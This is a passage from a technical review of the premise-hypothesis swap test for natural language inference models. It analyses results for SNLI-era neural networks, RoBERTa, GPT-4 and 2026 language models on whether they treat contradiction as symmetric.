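The most important improvement is to relabel swapped pairs of all three kinds, not only the neutral ones. The annotators shouldn't know the old labels or which pairs are swapped. Blanck and colleagues did this on a small scale when two of them labelled 100 shuffled pairs without seeing the expected labels. They disagreed at first on 14. Only 20 of the 100 were swapped SNLI pairs, and the logic allowed all of their final labels on those. That is encouraging, but 20 pairs are too few to be sure. Even if the logic ruled out the labels of 14% of all swapped pairs, a sample of 20 would contain no such pairs about one time in twenty.

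With corrected labels, a perfect model scores 100% on all three. The results should still be reported separately for each label, because in the example a model that always answered "neutral" would be right on 1,750 of 3,000 pairs, or 58%.

Researchers should also publish every answer in a table with three rows and three columns, as Blanck and colleagues do in percentages. If both sentences describe something possible, four cells should be empty: those for entailment or neutral pairs that the model now calls contradictions, and those for contradictions that it now calls entailments or neutral. These are the most informative cells without corrected labels. The numbers in the other cells depend on e and n. With corrected labels, the table can also show whether the pairs that the model still calls entailments are really mutual, since a model could match e exactly but pick the wrong pairs.

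A tester can also look separately at the pairs that the model labelled correctly before the swap. If the model first misread a contradiction as neutral, the same answer after the swap doesn't show whether it treats contradiction as symmetric. Blanck and colleagues used this filter for their main results and kept 93% of the contradictions, 92% of the entailments and 87% of the neutral pairs. However, the filter favours easier pairs and selects different ones for each model, so a weak model may get an easier test than a strong one. It is therefore best to publish the unfiltered results as well, as they did in an appendix, and to compare two models on the pairs that both labelled correctly before the swap.

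Sentence length needs a separate control. One option is to use only pairs whose sentences are about equally long, like the ones about the soccer game. Another is to compare the model's accuracy on swapped pairs with its accuracy on ordinary pairs whose hypotheses are just as long. If the model does just as badly on the ordinary pairs, the order of the sentences is probably not the problem.

Adjusting *a* and *the* after the swap would control for reference. Blanck and colleagues similarly removed expressions that referred back to the premise from the hypotheses they showed to language models.

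The test should also include neutral pairs about different things. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple but Challenging*, found that models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI label *The apple is expensive* and *The banana is expensive* as a contradiction. None of the models reached 30% accuracy on a large set of such neutral pairs. They seemed to treat any two sentences as descriptions of the same event, and they did better when the hypothesis repeated the premise and added something, as in *The apple is expensive and the orange is juicy*. A model with this bias can give the same wrong answer in both orders, and the bias will raise its score if the test contains only real contradictions.

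Replacing the premise is a quick way to check whether a model uses it. de Paiva and colleagues gave four language models 279 mathematical hypotheses, each with the same unrelated premise, *Right adjoints preserve limits*. The models correctly answered "neutral" for essentially all of them. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would still have labeled many of them entailments or contradictions.

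Finally, the test needs pairs that a model can't label correctly using rules based on word overlap and opposites. Sentences that exchange the subject and object, like those about the doctors and the lawyer, should be neutral in both orders. Pairs of opposites that appear in only one order in the training data would show whether a model has learned that contradiction is symmetric or has only memorised which words go together. Such pairs are easy to find for a model trained on SNLI but almost impossible to find for a large language model whose training data are secret. For those models, invented words defined in the prompt may be the best substitute.

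## How did the neural models of 2018 do?

Wang and colleagues ran the swap test on six neural networks, five of them published between 2016 and 2018. These designs are now history. BERT soon overtook them, and large language models have since taken over much of BERT's work. All six represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from text, but they compare the two sentences in different ways:

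- CBOW (continuous bag of words) averages the word vectors, which discards word order, and passes the result to a small classifier.
- InferSent, which Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) presented in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, turns each sentence into a single vector with an LSTM, a network that reads word by word, and then compares the two vectors.
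- DGA (deep gated attention), from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017) in *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference*, has a similar design but gives some words more weight than others when it builds a sentence's vector.
- ESIM (enhanced sequential inference model), from Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016) in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, matches each word with related words in the other sentence and compares them before it judges the whole pair.
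- KIM (knowledge-based inference model), from Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017) in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, is ESIM with added facts from WordNet about how words are related, such as which are opposites.
- ADV is Minervini and Riedel's method, which penalises a network during training for breaking rules such as the symmetry of contradiction.

The table shows each model's test accuracy, in percent, before and after the swap, scored against the original labels. The last column is the sum of the three post-swap accuracies, each expressed as a fraction.

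| Model | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | Sum after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 85.6 → 8.0 | 74.0 → 58.0 | 65.9 → 58.9 | 1.25 |
| InferSent | 88.0 → 8.7 | 85.9 → 68.2 | 79.5 → 71.2 | 1.48 |
| DGA | 85.4 → 42.2 | 71.1 → 65.0 | 70.0 → 61.9 | 1.69 |
| ESIM | 88.4 → 32.4 | 86.1 → 70.1 | 80.1 → 72.0 | 1.75 |
| KIM | 89.5 → 9.5 | 84.5 → 79.6 | 78.1 → 67.5 | 1.57 |
| ADV | 85.4 → 86.0 | 75.1 → 64.6 | 70.5 → 50.7 | 2.01 |

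KIM comes closest to the expected pattern, as its accuracy falls sharply on entailment and only slightly on contradiction. Wang and colleagues were relieved that every model stayed above chance on contradiction and neutral pairs. The scores support the slightly stronger conclusion that all six models made some use of the premise, since each model's accuracies on those two labels add up to more than 1, which a hypothesis-only model cannot achieve.

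### The fall on entailment pairs

After the swap, CBOW, InferSent and KIM each still labelled fewer than 10% of the entailment pairs as entailment. That is probably about right for SNLI, where a later model gave that label to 8.4% of the swapped entailment pairs. But CBOW had the lowest rate of the three, so this measure alone would rank it best, although it is the crudest model and cannot distinguish *The doctors visited the lawyer* from *The lawyer visited the doctors*.

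Sentence length may explain part of the fall. Minervini and Riedel noticed that, on pairs where their networks gave inconsistent answers, the networks tended to predict entailment from a longer sentence to a shorter one. A model with this tendency will mostly stop predicting entailment after the swap, whether or not it infers how the sentences are related.

The table also doesn't show whether "neutral" or "contradiction" replaced "entailment". Minervini and Riedel provide indirect evidence for ESIM, since they ran their own copy on SNLI's training pairs in both orders. Of the 200,852 pairs it labeled "entailment", it labeled only 3.2% "contradiction" after the swap, so most of the labels that changed probably became "neutral". The share relabeled "contradiction" was 5.9% for DAM and 12.3% for cBiLSTM, an older LSTM network. But the networks had been trained on these pairs and may have done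 worse on new ones.

### Losses on contradictions

InferSent's accuracy on contradictions fell from 85.9% to 68.2% when the premise and hypothesis were swapped. If the labels are still correct after the swap, a model that reasons should lose no accuracy. People might label some of the swapped pairs differently (see "Do people label contradictions symmetrically?"), but that can hardly explain why InferSent lost 17.7 points and KIM only 4.9.

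InferSent uses the same encoder for both sentences, so a sentence gets the same vector in either position. The final classifier receives the premise's vector, the hypothesis's vector, and the absolute difference and the product of the two, both computed number by number. The difference and the product are the same in both orders, so if InferSent changes its answer after a swap, it can only be because the two sentence vectors have changed places.

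This also weakens the excuse that swapped hypotheses are unusually long, because InferSent's encoder was trained on long captions. Only the classifier gets an unfamiliar input, with a caption's vector where a hypothesis's vector used to be. If the classifier had relied only on the differences and the product to detect contradictions, the swap would have had no effect.

DGA's classifier receives the same four kinds of input. When Chen and colleagues removed the two that stay the same when the sentences are swapped, accuracy on matched MultiNLI fell only from 73.5% to 69.7%. A classifier of this kind can therefore get most of its accuracy from the remaining two vectors, which have fixed positions, so it could rely on cues that work only in the hypothesis.

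### What word knowledge adds

KIM and ESIM are a useful comparison because they differ mainly in KIM's use of facts from WordNet. ESIM was slightly better on contradictions before the swap, but KIM was 9.5 points ahead afterwards.

A likely reason is that ESIM had to learn opposites from its training pairs, and learned some of them in one order only. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues found this when they swapped the opposites in contradictions. ESIM scored 93.3% on all the swapped contradictions, but only 60.0% on those whose opposites had never appeared in that order in the training data. KIM doesn't need to have seen both orders, because its input marks *wet* and *dry* as opposites whichever sentence each word is in.

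The WordNet facts also include directional relations. The feature for "more general word" is 0.875 when *dog* is in the premise and *canid* is in the hypothesis, and 0 when they are reversed. KIM thus receives symmetric information that can help with contradiction and directional information that can help with entailment. Its scores are consistent with this, since after the swap it kept most of its contradictions and lost nearly all its entailments.

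Other results suggest that the knowledge is useful beyond the swap test. On SNLI itself, Chen and colleagues reported similar accuracy for the two models, 88.6% for KIM and 88.0% for ESIM. On a separate set of 8,193 pairs that depend on knowing how words are related, KIM scored 83.5% and ESIM 65.6%. In one of their SNLI examples, someone is standing in a wheat field in the premise and in a corn field in the hypothesis. ESIM labelled the pair an entailment. KIM, which had the information that wheat and corn are different kinds of cereal, correctly labelled it a contradiction. It counts in the swap test's favour that it revealed a difference between the models that SNLI accuracy barely shows.

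KIM's overall lead over ESIM is smaller than its lead on swapped contradiction pairs. Averaged over the two labels, KIM scored 73.6% and ESIM 71.1%. KIM did worse than ESIM on swapped neutral pairs (67.5% against 72.0%), so it may just have been more likely to answer "contradiction". Wang and colleagues conjectured that the added knowledge removes misleading cues from contradictions but introduces new ones for neutral pairs.

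### DGA's small losses

Wang and colleagues described DGA's drop as "quite minor" and suggested that gated attention, the model's method of weighting words, helps to exclude superficial cues. They concluded that DGA and KIM are the models that are powerful at the level of meaning, partly because of a second experiment (see "Does training a model to respect the symmetry make it reason better?").

DGA's results on the entailment pairs do not support this praise. It still answered "entailment" for 42.2% of them after the swap. If 8.4% of the pairs are mutual entailments, at least a third of DGA's answers on the swapped pairs were wrong. Even if a fifth were mutual, at least 22% of its answers would be wrong. By Wang and colleagues' criterion, a model should show a significant drop on these pairs, and DGA's drop of 43.2 points was the smallest apart from ADV's.

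DGA lost little accuracy on contradictions and neutral pairs, but it started lower, at 71.1% and 70.0%. After the swap, it was behind InferSent, ESIM and KIM on both labels.

The explanation by gated attention is also untested, because Wang and colleagues did not run DGA without it. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, removing gated attention lowered accuracy on matched MultiNLI from 73.5% to 72.8% and did not change the mismatched score of 73.6%. The effect could be larger on swapped pairs, but nobody has shown that it is.

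### ADV and the trouble with one overall score

ADV's accuracy on entailment rose slightly after the swap, from 85.4% to 86.0%. Wang and colleagues rightly treated this as a warning. If about 8% of the pairs are mutual entailments, ADV got more than three quarters of the swapped pairs wrong.

The rules used in ADV's training may have allowed this. They forbid an entailment from becoming a contradiction after the swap, but none requires a one-way entailment to become neutral. A network can therefore predict "entailment" in both orders without penalty. Sentence order did affect ADV's predictions, because its other two scores changed. Its loss of 10.5 points on contradictions is puzzling, since one of the rules requires a contradiction to remain one after the swap, and KIM lost less than half as much without such a rule.

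Averaging the three swapped accuracies would reward ADV for its worst mistake, which is to keep predicting entailment after the swap, when that label is usually wrong. ADV would rank first with 67% and CBOW last with 42%. ADV's sum of 2.01 is even higher than the 1.95 of the perfect model in the earlier example. Its whole lead over CBOW comes from entailment pairs. On contradiction and neutral pairs together, CBOW averaged 58.5% and ADV 57.7%, the two lowest scores of the six models.

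### How far the scores can be trusted

Wang and colleagues ran each model's public code with its default settings. Since SNLI has nearly equal numbers of each label, averaging a model's three accuracies before the swap should roughly reproduce its published score:

| Model | Published accuracy on SNLI | Average before the swap |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| DGA | 85.5% | 75.5% |
| ESIM | 88.0% | 84.9% |
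| KIM | 88.6% | 84.0% |
| ADV | 81.1% to 87.6% | 77.0% |

Only InferSent matches. ADV has a range because Minervini and Riedel applied their method to three networks, and Wang and colleagues did not say which they used. Their version was weaker than all three, so its strange behaviour on entailment may not be typical of the method.

Wang and colleagues also did not name the dataset behind these results. The scores of InferSent, ESIM and KIM suggest that it was SNLI, since InferSent's is consistent with that dataset and the other two are well above the 77% that ESIM and KIM each reached on MultiNLI. But DGA's average of 75.5% is ten points below its SNLI score and close to the 73.5% it reached on MultiNLI, and its creators built it for a competition on that corpus. DGA may have been tested, or only trained, on a different dataset from the other models. In either case, comparing its drops with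 theirs would mean little.

CBOW's accuracy on neutral pairs before the swap was 65.9% on the test set but 87.4% on the development set, and one of these figures looks like an error. Both SNLI sets have more than 3,000 neutral pairs, so a gap of 21.5 points cannot be due to chance. No other score differs by more than six points between the two sets.

Each model has only one score per label and set, with no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. Differences of two or three points, such as the one between KIM and ESIM on the two labels together, could be due to the networks' random starting values. The 9.5-point difference on contradictions is harder to explain that way.

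### Did the models make the same mistakes?

If all the models failed on the same pairs, the pairs themselves might be at fault, for example because their labels no longer hold. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing the 400 pairs that each model, except CBOW, most often got wrong. The lists hardly overlap. KIM's list shares seven pairs with ADV's and five with InferSent's, ESIM's and ADV's share five, and no other two lists share any. Wang and colleagues concluded that the mistakes depend mostly on the model.

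The lists are too short to support that. InferSent got about 5,000 of SNLI's roughly 9,800 swapped test pairs wrong when marked by the old labels, and a list contains only 400 of them. If two models made exactly the same 5,000 mistakes and each list were a random selection from them, the lists would share only about 32 pairs.

The overlap is suspiciously small. Two lists of 400 drawn at random from all the test pairs would have about 16 in common, and these have at most seven. Wang and colleagues did not specify which set they used, and the lists may come from the training set, which has about 550,000 pairs. Two random lists from that set would usually share no pairs, so an overlap of five or seven would suggest that the models make some of the same mistakes.

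The contents of the lists are just as hard to reconcile with the main results. After the swap, most of the answers that count as wrong should be on entailment pairs, except for DGA and ADV. The next table compares the share of entailment pairs among all the wrong answers, calculated from the test scores, with their share in the lists:

| Model | Entailment pairs among all wrong answers | Entailment pairs in the list | Contradictions called "neutral" in the list |
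|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 60% | 15% | 43% |
| DGA | 44% | 11% | 42% |
| ESIM | 54% | 16% | 40% |
| KIM | 63% | 18% | 33% |
| ADV | 14% | 14% | 42% |

The two shares agree only for ADV. The most persistent mistakes need not resemble the rest, but a model that rejects nine out of ten swapped entailments should make many persistent mistakes. The paper does not explain the disagreement. It also says that ADV calls the smallest share of contradictions "neutral", but its own figures show that KIM does.

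The lists do agree that when a model got a contradiction wrong, it answered "neutral" more than nine times in ten. The models may have taken a shortcut by relying on the length of the hypothesis, or they may have treated the two sentences as being about different people, which would be a defensible reading.

Reading the pairs could distinguish the two, but Wang and colleagues printed none of them and did not report checking the swapped labels by hand. Such a check was feasible, since Minervini and Riedel had hand-labelled swapped SNLI pairs, up to 1,000 for each of their three networks, for test sets published a month earlier.

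## Do later models respect the symmetry?

In January 2026, Blanck and colleagues reported the most detailed swap test since 2018. They tested RoBERTa, a refined version of the language model BERT, with an added component that bases each answer on stretches of the text. This combination had recently been among the best on SNLI.

They changed SNLI's training data slightly, replacing 75,000 pairs with new ones whose hypotheses came from DeepSeek-R1, a large language model. The new pairs used old SNLI hypotheses as premises, so the model saw many of these short sentences in both roles during training. But it never saw SNLI's original captions as hypotheses, the role a swap gives them.

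On SNLI's ordinary test pairs, the model reached an F1 score of 90.7%. A version that saw only the hypothesis reached 69.8%.

### RoBERTa's answers on swapped pairs

The main results cover the pairs that the model labelled correctly before the swap:

| Label before the swap | Pairs | "Entailment" after | "Contradiction" after | "Neutral" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 3,094 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.1% |
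| Contradiction | 3,023 | 0.4% | 79.5% | 20.1% |
| Neutral | 2,800 | 12.8% | 8.7% | 78.5% |

The entailment row is close to what a model that reasons should produce, although the unusually long hypotheses may also have made the model more likely to predict "neutral". In the neutral row, the 12.8% that became entailments may be right, because some neutral hypotheses entail their premises. The 8.7% that became contradictions can't be right if both sentences describe something possible and keep their meaning when swapped.

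The model gave about 940 of the 8,917 pairs two answers that can't both be correct. About 610 of these were contradictions that changed to "neutral", which is a fifth of the contradiction row.

The next table covers all of SNLI's test pairs, including those the model first got wrong, so its figures are more comparable with those for KIM, the 2018 network that came closest to the expected pattern. The last row shows a second RoBERTa, which Blanck and colleagues trained in the same way but on 75,000 pairs from Llama 3.3, another large language model.

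| Model | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIM | 89.5 → 9.5 | 84.5 → 79.6 | 78.1 → 67.5 |
| RoBERTa with DeepSeek-R1's pairs | 91.9 → 8.7 | 93.4 → 76.2 | 87.0 → 78.0 |
| RoBERTa with Llama 3.3's pairs | 91.9 → 8.2 | 93.6 → 83.7 | 88.0 → 77.7 |

Before the swap, RoBERTa was about nine points more accurate than KIM on contradictions. But after the swap, the version with DeepSeek-R1's pairs lost 17.2 points and fell behind KIM, which lost only 4.9.

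The version with Llama's pairs lost 9.9 points. The two versions differ only in which language model wrote roughly a seventh of the training data, and their results on entailment and neutral pairs are almost identical. Blanck and colleagues give a single result for each version, so the difference on contradictions may come from the new pairs or from chance variation between training runs. Either way, 79.5% is the result for one trained model, not for RoBERTa in general.

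### Why a fifth of the contradictions became neutral

Blanck and colleagues read 100 swapped contradictions to find out what had gone wrong. The model still labeled 50 of them contradictions but changed its label for the other 50 to neutral.

| Feature of the swapped pair | Still "contradiction" (50 pairs) | Now "neutral" (50 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| *The man* comes before *a man*, or similar | 8 | 25 |
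| Arguably neutral in both orders | 0 | 7 |
| Premise contains *not* | 0 | 3 |
| Premise is a command | 0 | 1 |

When *the man* comes first, a reader may take *a man* to be somebody else. This order was three times as common in the sample of pairs that became neutral as in the sample that stayed contradictions. But the model kept four times as many contradictions as it turned neutral, so the two samples represent groups of different sizes. If both samples are typical, about 23% of the swapped contradictions have this order, and the model called roughly 44% of those neutral, compared with 13% of the rest. These rates are rough, but they suggest that reference matters a good deal and doesn't explain every change to neutral.

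A "neutral" answer is also justifiable for the seven pairs that are arguably neutral in both orders. That leaves at least 18 of the 50 without a good justification, which corresponds to about 7% of all the swapped contradictions. In the three pairs with *not*, the word was in the hypothesis before the swap, so a model that had learned to treat *not* in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction would make this mistake.

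Another experiment suggests that reference may explain less than the sample implies. It used a caption a, a hypothesis b that a entails, and a sentence c that DeepSeek-R1 wrote to contradict b, so a and c also contradict each other. The model called 98.3% of 3,001 such pairs contradictions when a came first, but only 74.3% when c came first.

That loss of 24.0 points is slightly larger than the 20.5 points on SNLI's own pairs. Yet c should contain fewer phrases like *the man*, because Blanck and colleagues edited such references out of the examples in DeepSeek-R1's prompt. They did not count the references that remained, so this evidence is only suggestive.

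The model did much better on entailment. When a entailed b and b entailed c, it labeled 96.8% of the pairs of a and c as entailment when a came first, and 94.3% as neutral when c came first.

### Does the existential-import reading fit better?

Blanck and colleagues also used the model's answers to ask which meaning of the labels it had learned. They concluded, with some caution, that its answers fit the existential-import reading, which requires the premise to be possible, better than the strict-conditional reading. Much of their evidence comes from swapped contradictions:

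| Reading | Prediction after the swap | Answers allowed | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-conditional | contradiction | one | 79.5% |
| Existential-import | anything but entailment | two | 99.6% |

The second score can never be lower than the first, because "contradiction" fits both predictions and "neutral" fits only the second. Random guessing would score 33% on the first and 67% on the second, and a model that always answered "neutral" would score 0% and 100%. The 20-point gap therefore shows only that the model often answered "neutral".

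The existential-import reading doesn't justify most of those answers either. Under that reading, a contradiction can become neutral after the swap only if the original hypothesis is impossible. About a fifth of SNLI's false captions would have to describe impossible things to explain the result, and Blanck and colleagues list no such case among the 50 they read.

Two other rules look like a fairer comparison, because each allows two answers:

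- An entailment does not become a contradiction. This is valid on the existential-import reading, and the model obeyed it for 97.6% of pairs.
- A neutral pair does not become a contradiction. This is valid on the strict-conditional reading, and the model obeyed it for 91.3% of pairs.

However, each rule can fail under the other reading only when the original premise is impossible. SNLI's premises are captions of real photos, so both rules should hold under either reading. The difference between the two scores must have another cause, such as a tendency to treat any two different descriptions as conflicting.

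The results for the three-sentence rules are also inconclusive. Blanck and colleagues acknowledge that the model obeyed one of them 99.5% of the time, although that rule is invalid on the existential-import reading. They also noticed that the model tended to give a hypothesis the same label when the premise changed, which makes some of the rules easy to obey. For example, if a entails b and b contradicts c, then a contradicts c, but a model that looked only at c would also give (a, c) the same label as (b, c). A swap doesn't allow this shortcut, because the caption that becomes the hypothesis has no earlier label to repeat.

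A better test would compare impossible hypotheses, such as *The man is taller than himself*, with ordinary false captions. A model that has learned the existential-import reading should label only the impossible ones neutral after the swap.

### Fourteen other fine-tuned models

Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, a benchmark for the consistency of language models, had already swapped 3,237 SNLI contradictions. The number matches the contradictions in Blanck and colleagues' unfiltered test, so these are probably the same pairs. They tested seven kinds of model in two sizes and counted how often the label changed, averaging over five training runs:

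| Model | Labels changed, smaller size | Labels changed, larger size |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.1% | 10.2% |
| RoBERTa | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| ELECTRA | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| GPT-2 | 23.0% | 12.0% |
| BART | 14.4% | 7.5% |
| T5 | 10.6% | 8.3% |

RoBERTa changed its answer on fewer than 10% of the pairs. The comparable figures for Blanck and colleagues' two versions are at least 19% and 12%. Their generated training pairs, the added component or other details of training could explain the difference, but the comparison suggests that their main result understates how symmetric RoBERTa usually is.

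BERT's 10–12% is also far below the 43% that Li and colleagues found for it in 2019, probably because their randomly paired captions included more borderline cases than SNLI's contradictions do.

GPT-2 did worst, and Jang and colleagues inferred that its design is unsuited to consistency because the model reads text only from left to right. Weak performance in general is a more likely explanation. The smaller GPT-2 had an F1 score of 84.7% on ordinary SNLI pairs, while every other model reached at least 90%. The larger GPT-2 has the same design and was about as consistent as the smaller BERT.

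They left out SNLI's neutral pairs because swapping can change the right answer. They did include pairs labelled "not entailment" from the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) data, where they found that the premise was always more specific than the hypothesis. A more general hypothesis can't entail its premise, so the label should stay the same after the swap. The models changed between 6.7% and 33.3% of these labels.

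Five people each answered 30 questions about whether two sentences meant the same thing. Swapping the sentences changed their answers only 0.7% of the time, while the models changed between 3.7% and 14.5% of their answers on the same task. This task is easier than NLI because the right answer never depends on the order of the sentences, so the low human rate doesn't conflict with the much larger differences between the two groups who labelled SICK.

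### ChatGPT and GPT-4

A year later, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, gave samples of 200 pairs from the same benchmark to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Unlike the fine-tuned models, these two received only a written prompt. The table shows how often each model's answer changed after the swap, for all pairs and for those the model got right before the swap. The two prompts ask for the same judgement in different words.

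| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, first answer right | RTE, all | RTE, first answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompt 1 | 5.0% | 1.4% | 45.0% | 19.7% |
| ChatGPT, prompt 2 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 45.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4, prompt 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 54.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4, prompt 2 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 17.0% | 6.9% |

The SNLI figures look better than those of the fine-tuned models, but they may not be comparable. With prompt 1, the prompted models often confused "neutral" with "contradiction", so Jang and Lukasiewicz merged the two labels into "not entailment" when they tested paraphrases. An example suggests that they did the same for swapped pairs. Merging would hide changes from contradiction to neutral, by far the most common change in Blanck and colleagues' experiment. With the labels merged, Blanck and colleagues' RoBERTa would have changed its answer on only 0.4% of the contradictions it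 first got right, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4.

The paper mentions merging only for prompt 1. If prompt 2 kept all three labels, GPT-4 really was more symmetric than the 14 older models. But its 2.5% is only five changed answers out of 200.

One of the answers ChatGPT changed after the swap resembles the mistakes of older networks that relied on shared words. In the first sentence, a man climbs while a boy holds the rope. In the second, a man holds a rope for a boy who is about to climb. ChatGPT labeled the pair a contradiction in this order but an entailment when the sentences were swapped, even though the man and the boy have exchanged roles.

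The RTE figures for all pairs are hard to interpret because the measure can count consistent answers as violations. If GPT-4 wrongly judges that the premise entails the hypothesis, and sees no entailment in the other direction, it should answer "not entailment" after the swap. The measure counts that answer as a violation. The two RTE figures for GPT-4 with prompt 1 are compatible only if it mislabelled at least two in five pairs before the swap.

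The figures for pairs that the models first got right avoid this problem. On those pairs, GPT-4 still changed 20.7% of its answers with one prompt and 6.9% with the other, so a model's consistency depends partly on how the question is asked. Adding two worked examples to ChatGPT's first prompt raised the share of answers it changed on SNLI from 5.0% to 14.0%.

### Contradictions between mathematical sentences

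Mathematical text should leave less doubt about what words refer to. De Paiva and colleagues (July 2025) wrote hypotheses for sentences from category theory abstracts, avoiding pronouns without a clear antecedent and trying to make every inference uncontroversial. In one of their contradictions, the premise is that a problem *is considered* and the hypothesis is that the same problem *is not discussed*.

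The researchers swapped the sentences in 93 contradictions and collected a judgement on each from five models, which they don't name. The answer was asymmetric in 49 cases. They report a total of 495 judgements, but five times 93 is 465, so the rate is about 10% or 11%, depending on which total is right. The wider study tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and several versions of Llama, which newer models have long since replaced.

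De Paiva and colleagues observe that this is better than the human labels in SICK. But the comparison favors the models, because each model judged both orders, while different people judged the two orders in SICK.

The errors also can't be just noise in how the models answer. When premise and hypothesis were the same sentence, the models called the pair an entailment in all but 3 of 2,312 cases. One model answered "neutral", explaining that there is no logical inference between identical statements.

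An invented language removes more outside knowledge than mathematics does. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (2020) describes four neural networks that learned relations between artificial sentences and then labelled pairs in reverse order. In one version of the experiment, they correctly labelled at least 98% of the reversed pairs whose sentences were logically independent, but only 74–86% of the pairs whose sentences were each other's negation. The results for negation varied widely between runs. Both relations are symmetric, so these networks had not learned symmetry as a general rule.

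### Does a model know which way an entailment runs?

The swap test asks for a change as well as for stability, since a one-way entailment should become neutral. *Shopped in* entails *went to*, for example, but people also go to shops without buying anything. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) reports tests of RoBERTa on pairs of this kind, using a score on which chance is 0% and perfect performance is 100%:

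| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Tell one-way entailments from the same pairs reversed | 82.9% |
| The same task with the premise hidden | 48.9% |
| Tell paraphrases from one-way entailments | 26.9% |
| The same task for a model that can't use the order | 19.8% |

Much of the high first score must come from the hypothesis alone, because the model still does well on the second, where the premise is hidden and it can't compare the two verbs. It may have learned that hypotheses with general verbs, such as *went to*, are usually entailed, while those with specific verbs, such as *shopped in*, usually aren't.

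Performance on other pairs supports this suspicion. RoBERTa scored 24.7% on the full dataset after training only on one-way entailments and their reversals, compared with 77.7% after training on all of it. The researchers concluded that the model had little ability to learn the direction of entailment, though they added that their scores couldn't measure exactly how much ability it had once the artifacts were discounted.

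This result is now mainly of historical interest. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), in *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk*, tested GPT-3.5 and seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by asking which of two verbs entails the other, if either does. They also tested contraposition by asking whether the negation of the second verb entails the negation of the first. The models did moderately well, and examples in the prompt could help, but none solved the task perfectly. These models are also old and mostly small, so the results don't show how well today's best models judge the direction of entailment.

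### What is known about the models of 2026

No published swap test seems to cover the leading language models of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from tests that make other changes to a question and check whether the answers still agree.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions and reworded each in four ways, for instance with a double negation or the passive voice. A model counts as consistent on a question only if it gets all five versions right. They tested the models in April 2026:

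| Model | Original question right | All five versions right | Score on contrapositives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% |

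Part of the gap between the first two columns arises because getting all five versions right is harder than getting one right. If GPT-5.4 had a 98.9% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, it would get all five right 94.6% of the time. Its actual rate is 86.6%, eight points lower, so rewording also causes extra mistakes.

The contrapositive questions come closest to the logic of a swap. One of them replaces *If it is raining, then the ground is wet* with *If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining* and asks the same question. Contraposition is the principle that makes contradiction symmetric. However, the rewording adds two negations, and Gu and Chen found that negation itself was hard for several models. A swap adds no words. It also changes which sentence the model must take as given, while the reworded question still gives the fact that it is raining and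 asks about the same conclusion.

High reasoning effort raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all five versions from 85.7% to 97.7%, leaving out questions about quantifiers such as *all* and *some*. On the quantifier questions, that share fell from 92% to 20%, because the model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times in 250 and Gu and Chen marked all of those answers wrong. They blame excessive caution. But if some of the questions require inferring *some* from *all*, the model may have answered this way because it did not assume that the things in question exist, and many logicians would accept that.

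Jiang and Zhai tested GPT-5 on a related swap, which exchanges two names within a fact rather than a premise and a hypothesis. They reworded some facts in a list, so that *Amy is in front of Bob* became *Bob is behind Amy*. On one set of questions, GPT-5 was 90.5% accurate when the reworded facts were at the end of a chain and 82.8% accurate when the same number were at random places. Both versions preserve the meaning, so a model's apparent consistency can depend on a logically irrelevant detail of the test.

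A small model can pass a symmetry test without recognising when entailment fails. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 questions such as whether *Alice is a friend of Bob* entails *Bob is a friend of Alice*. It got 99.7% of these questions right. But it also answered "entailment" when asked whether *Alice is married to Bob* entails *Alice is married to Alice*, and it did not recognise any of the contradictions in the test.

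Twelve of the 18 models that Yuan and Vlachos tested, all with at most nine billion parameters, recognised fewer than 1% of the contradictions. Some of the expected labels are doubtful, since three people can all be next to one another, but that doesn't account for the models' wrong answers about Alice marrying herself.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests models before developers train them to answer questions. It uses the probabilities a model gives to possible next words to check whether the model respects logical constraints, including that two incompatible statements can't both be true. The models failed systematically, and on some constraints larger models did worse than smaller ones. Because the method measures the probability of continuations, its results may not match the labels the same model would give after further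 training.

In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger test consistency by splitting hypotheses into single claims, without swapping premise and hypothesis. A premise that entails the whole hypothesis must also entail every claim in it. According to Blanck and colleagues, the results show that high accuracy on whole pairs doesn't guarantee consistent answers about the parts, and that the models were less consistent on pairs they had labelled wrongly.

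This test can detect when a model reaches the right label without checking every claim, which a swap might miss. But the test always puts the premise first, so a model could pass it while treating contradiction as a one-way relation.

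## Does training a model to respect the symmetry make it reason better?

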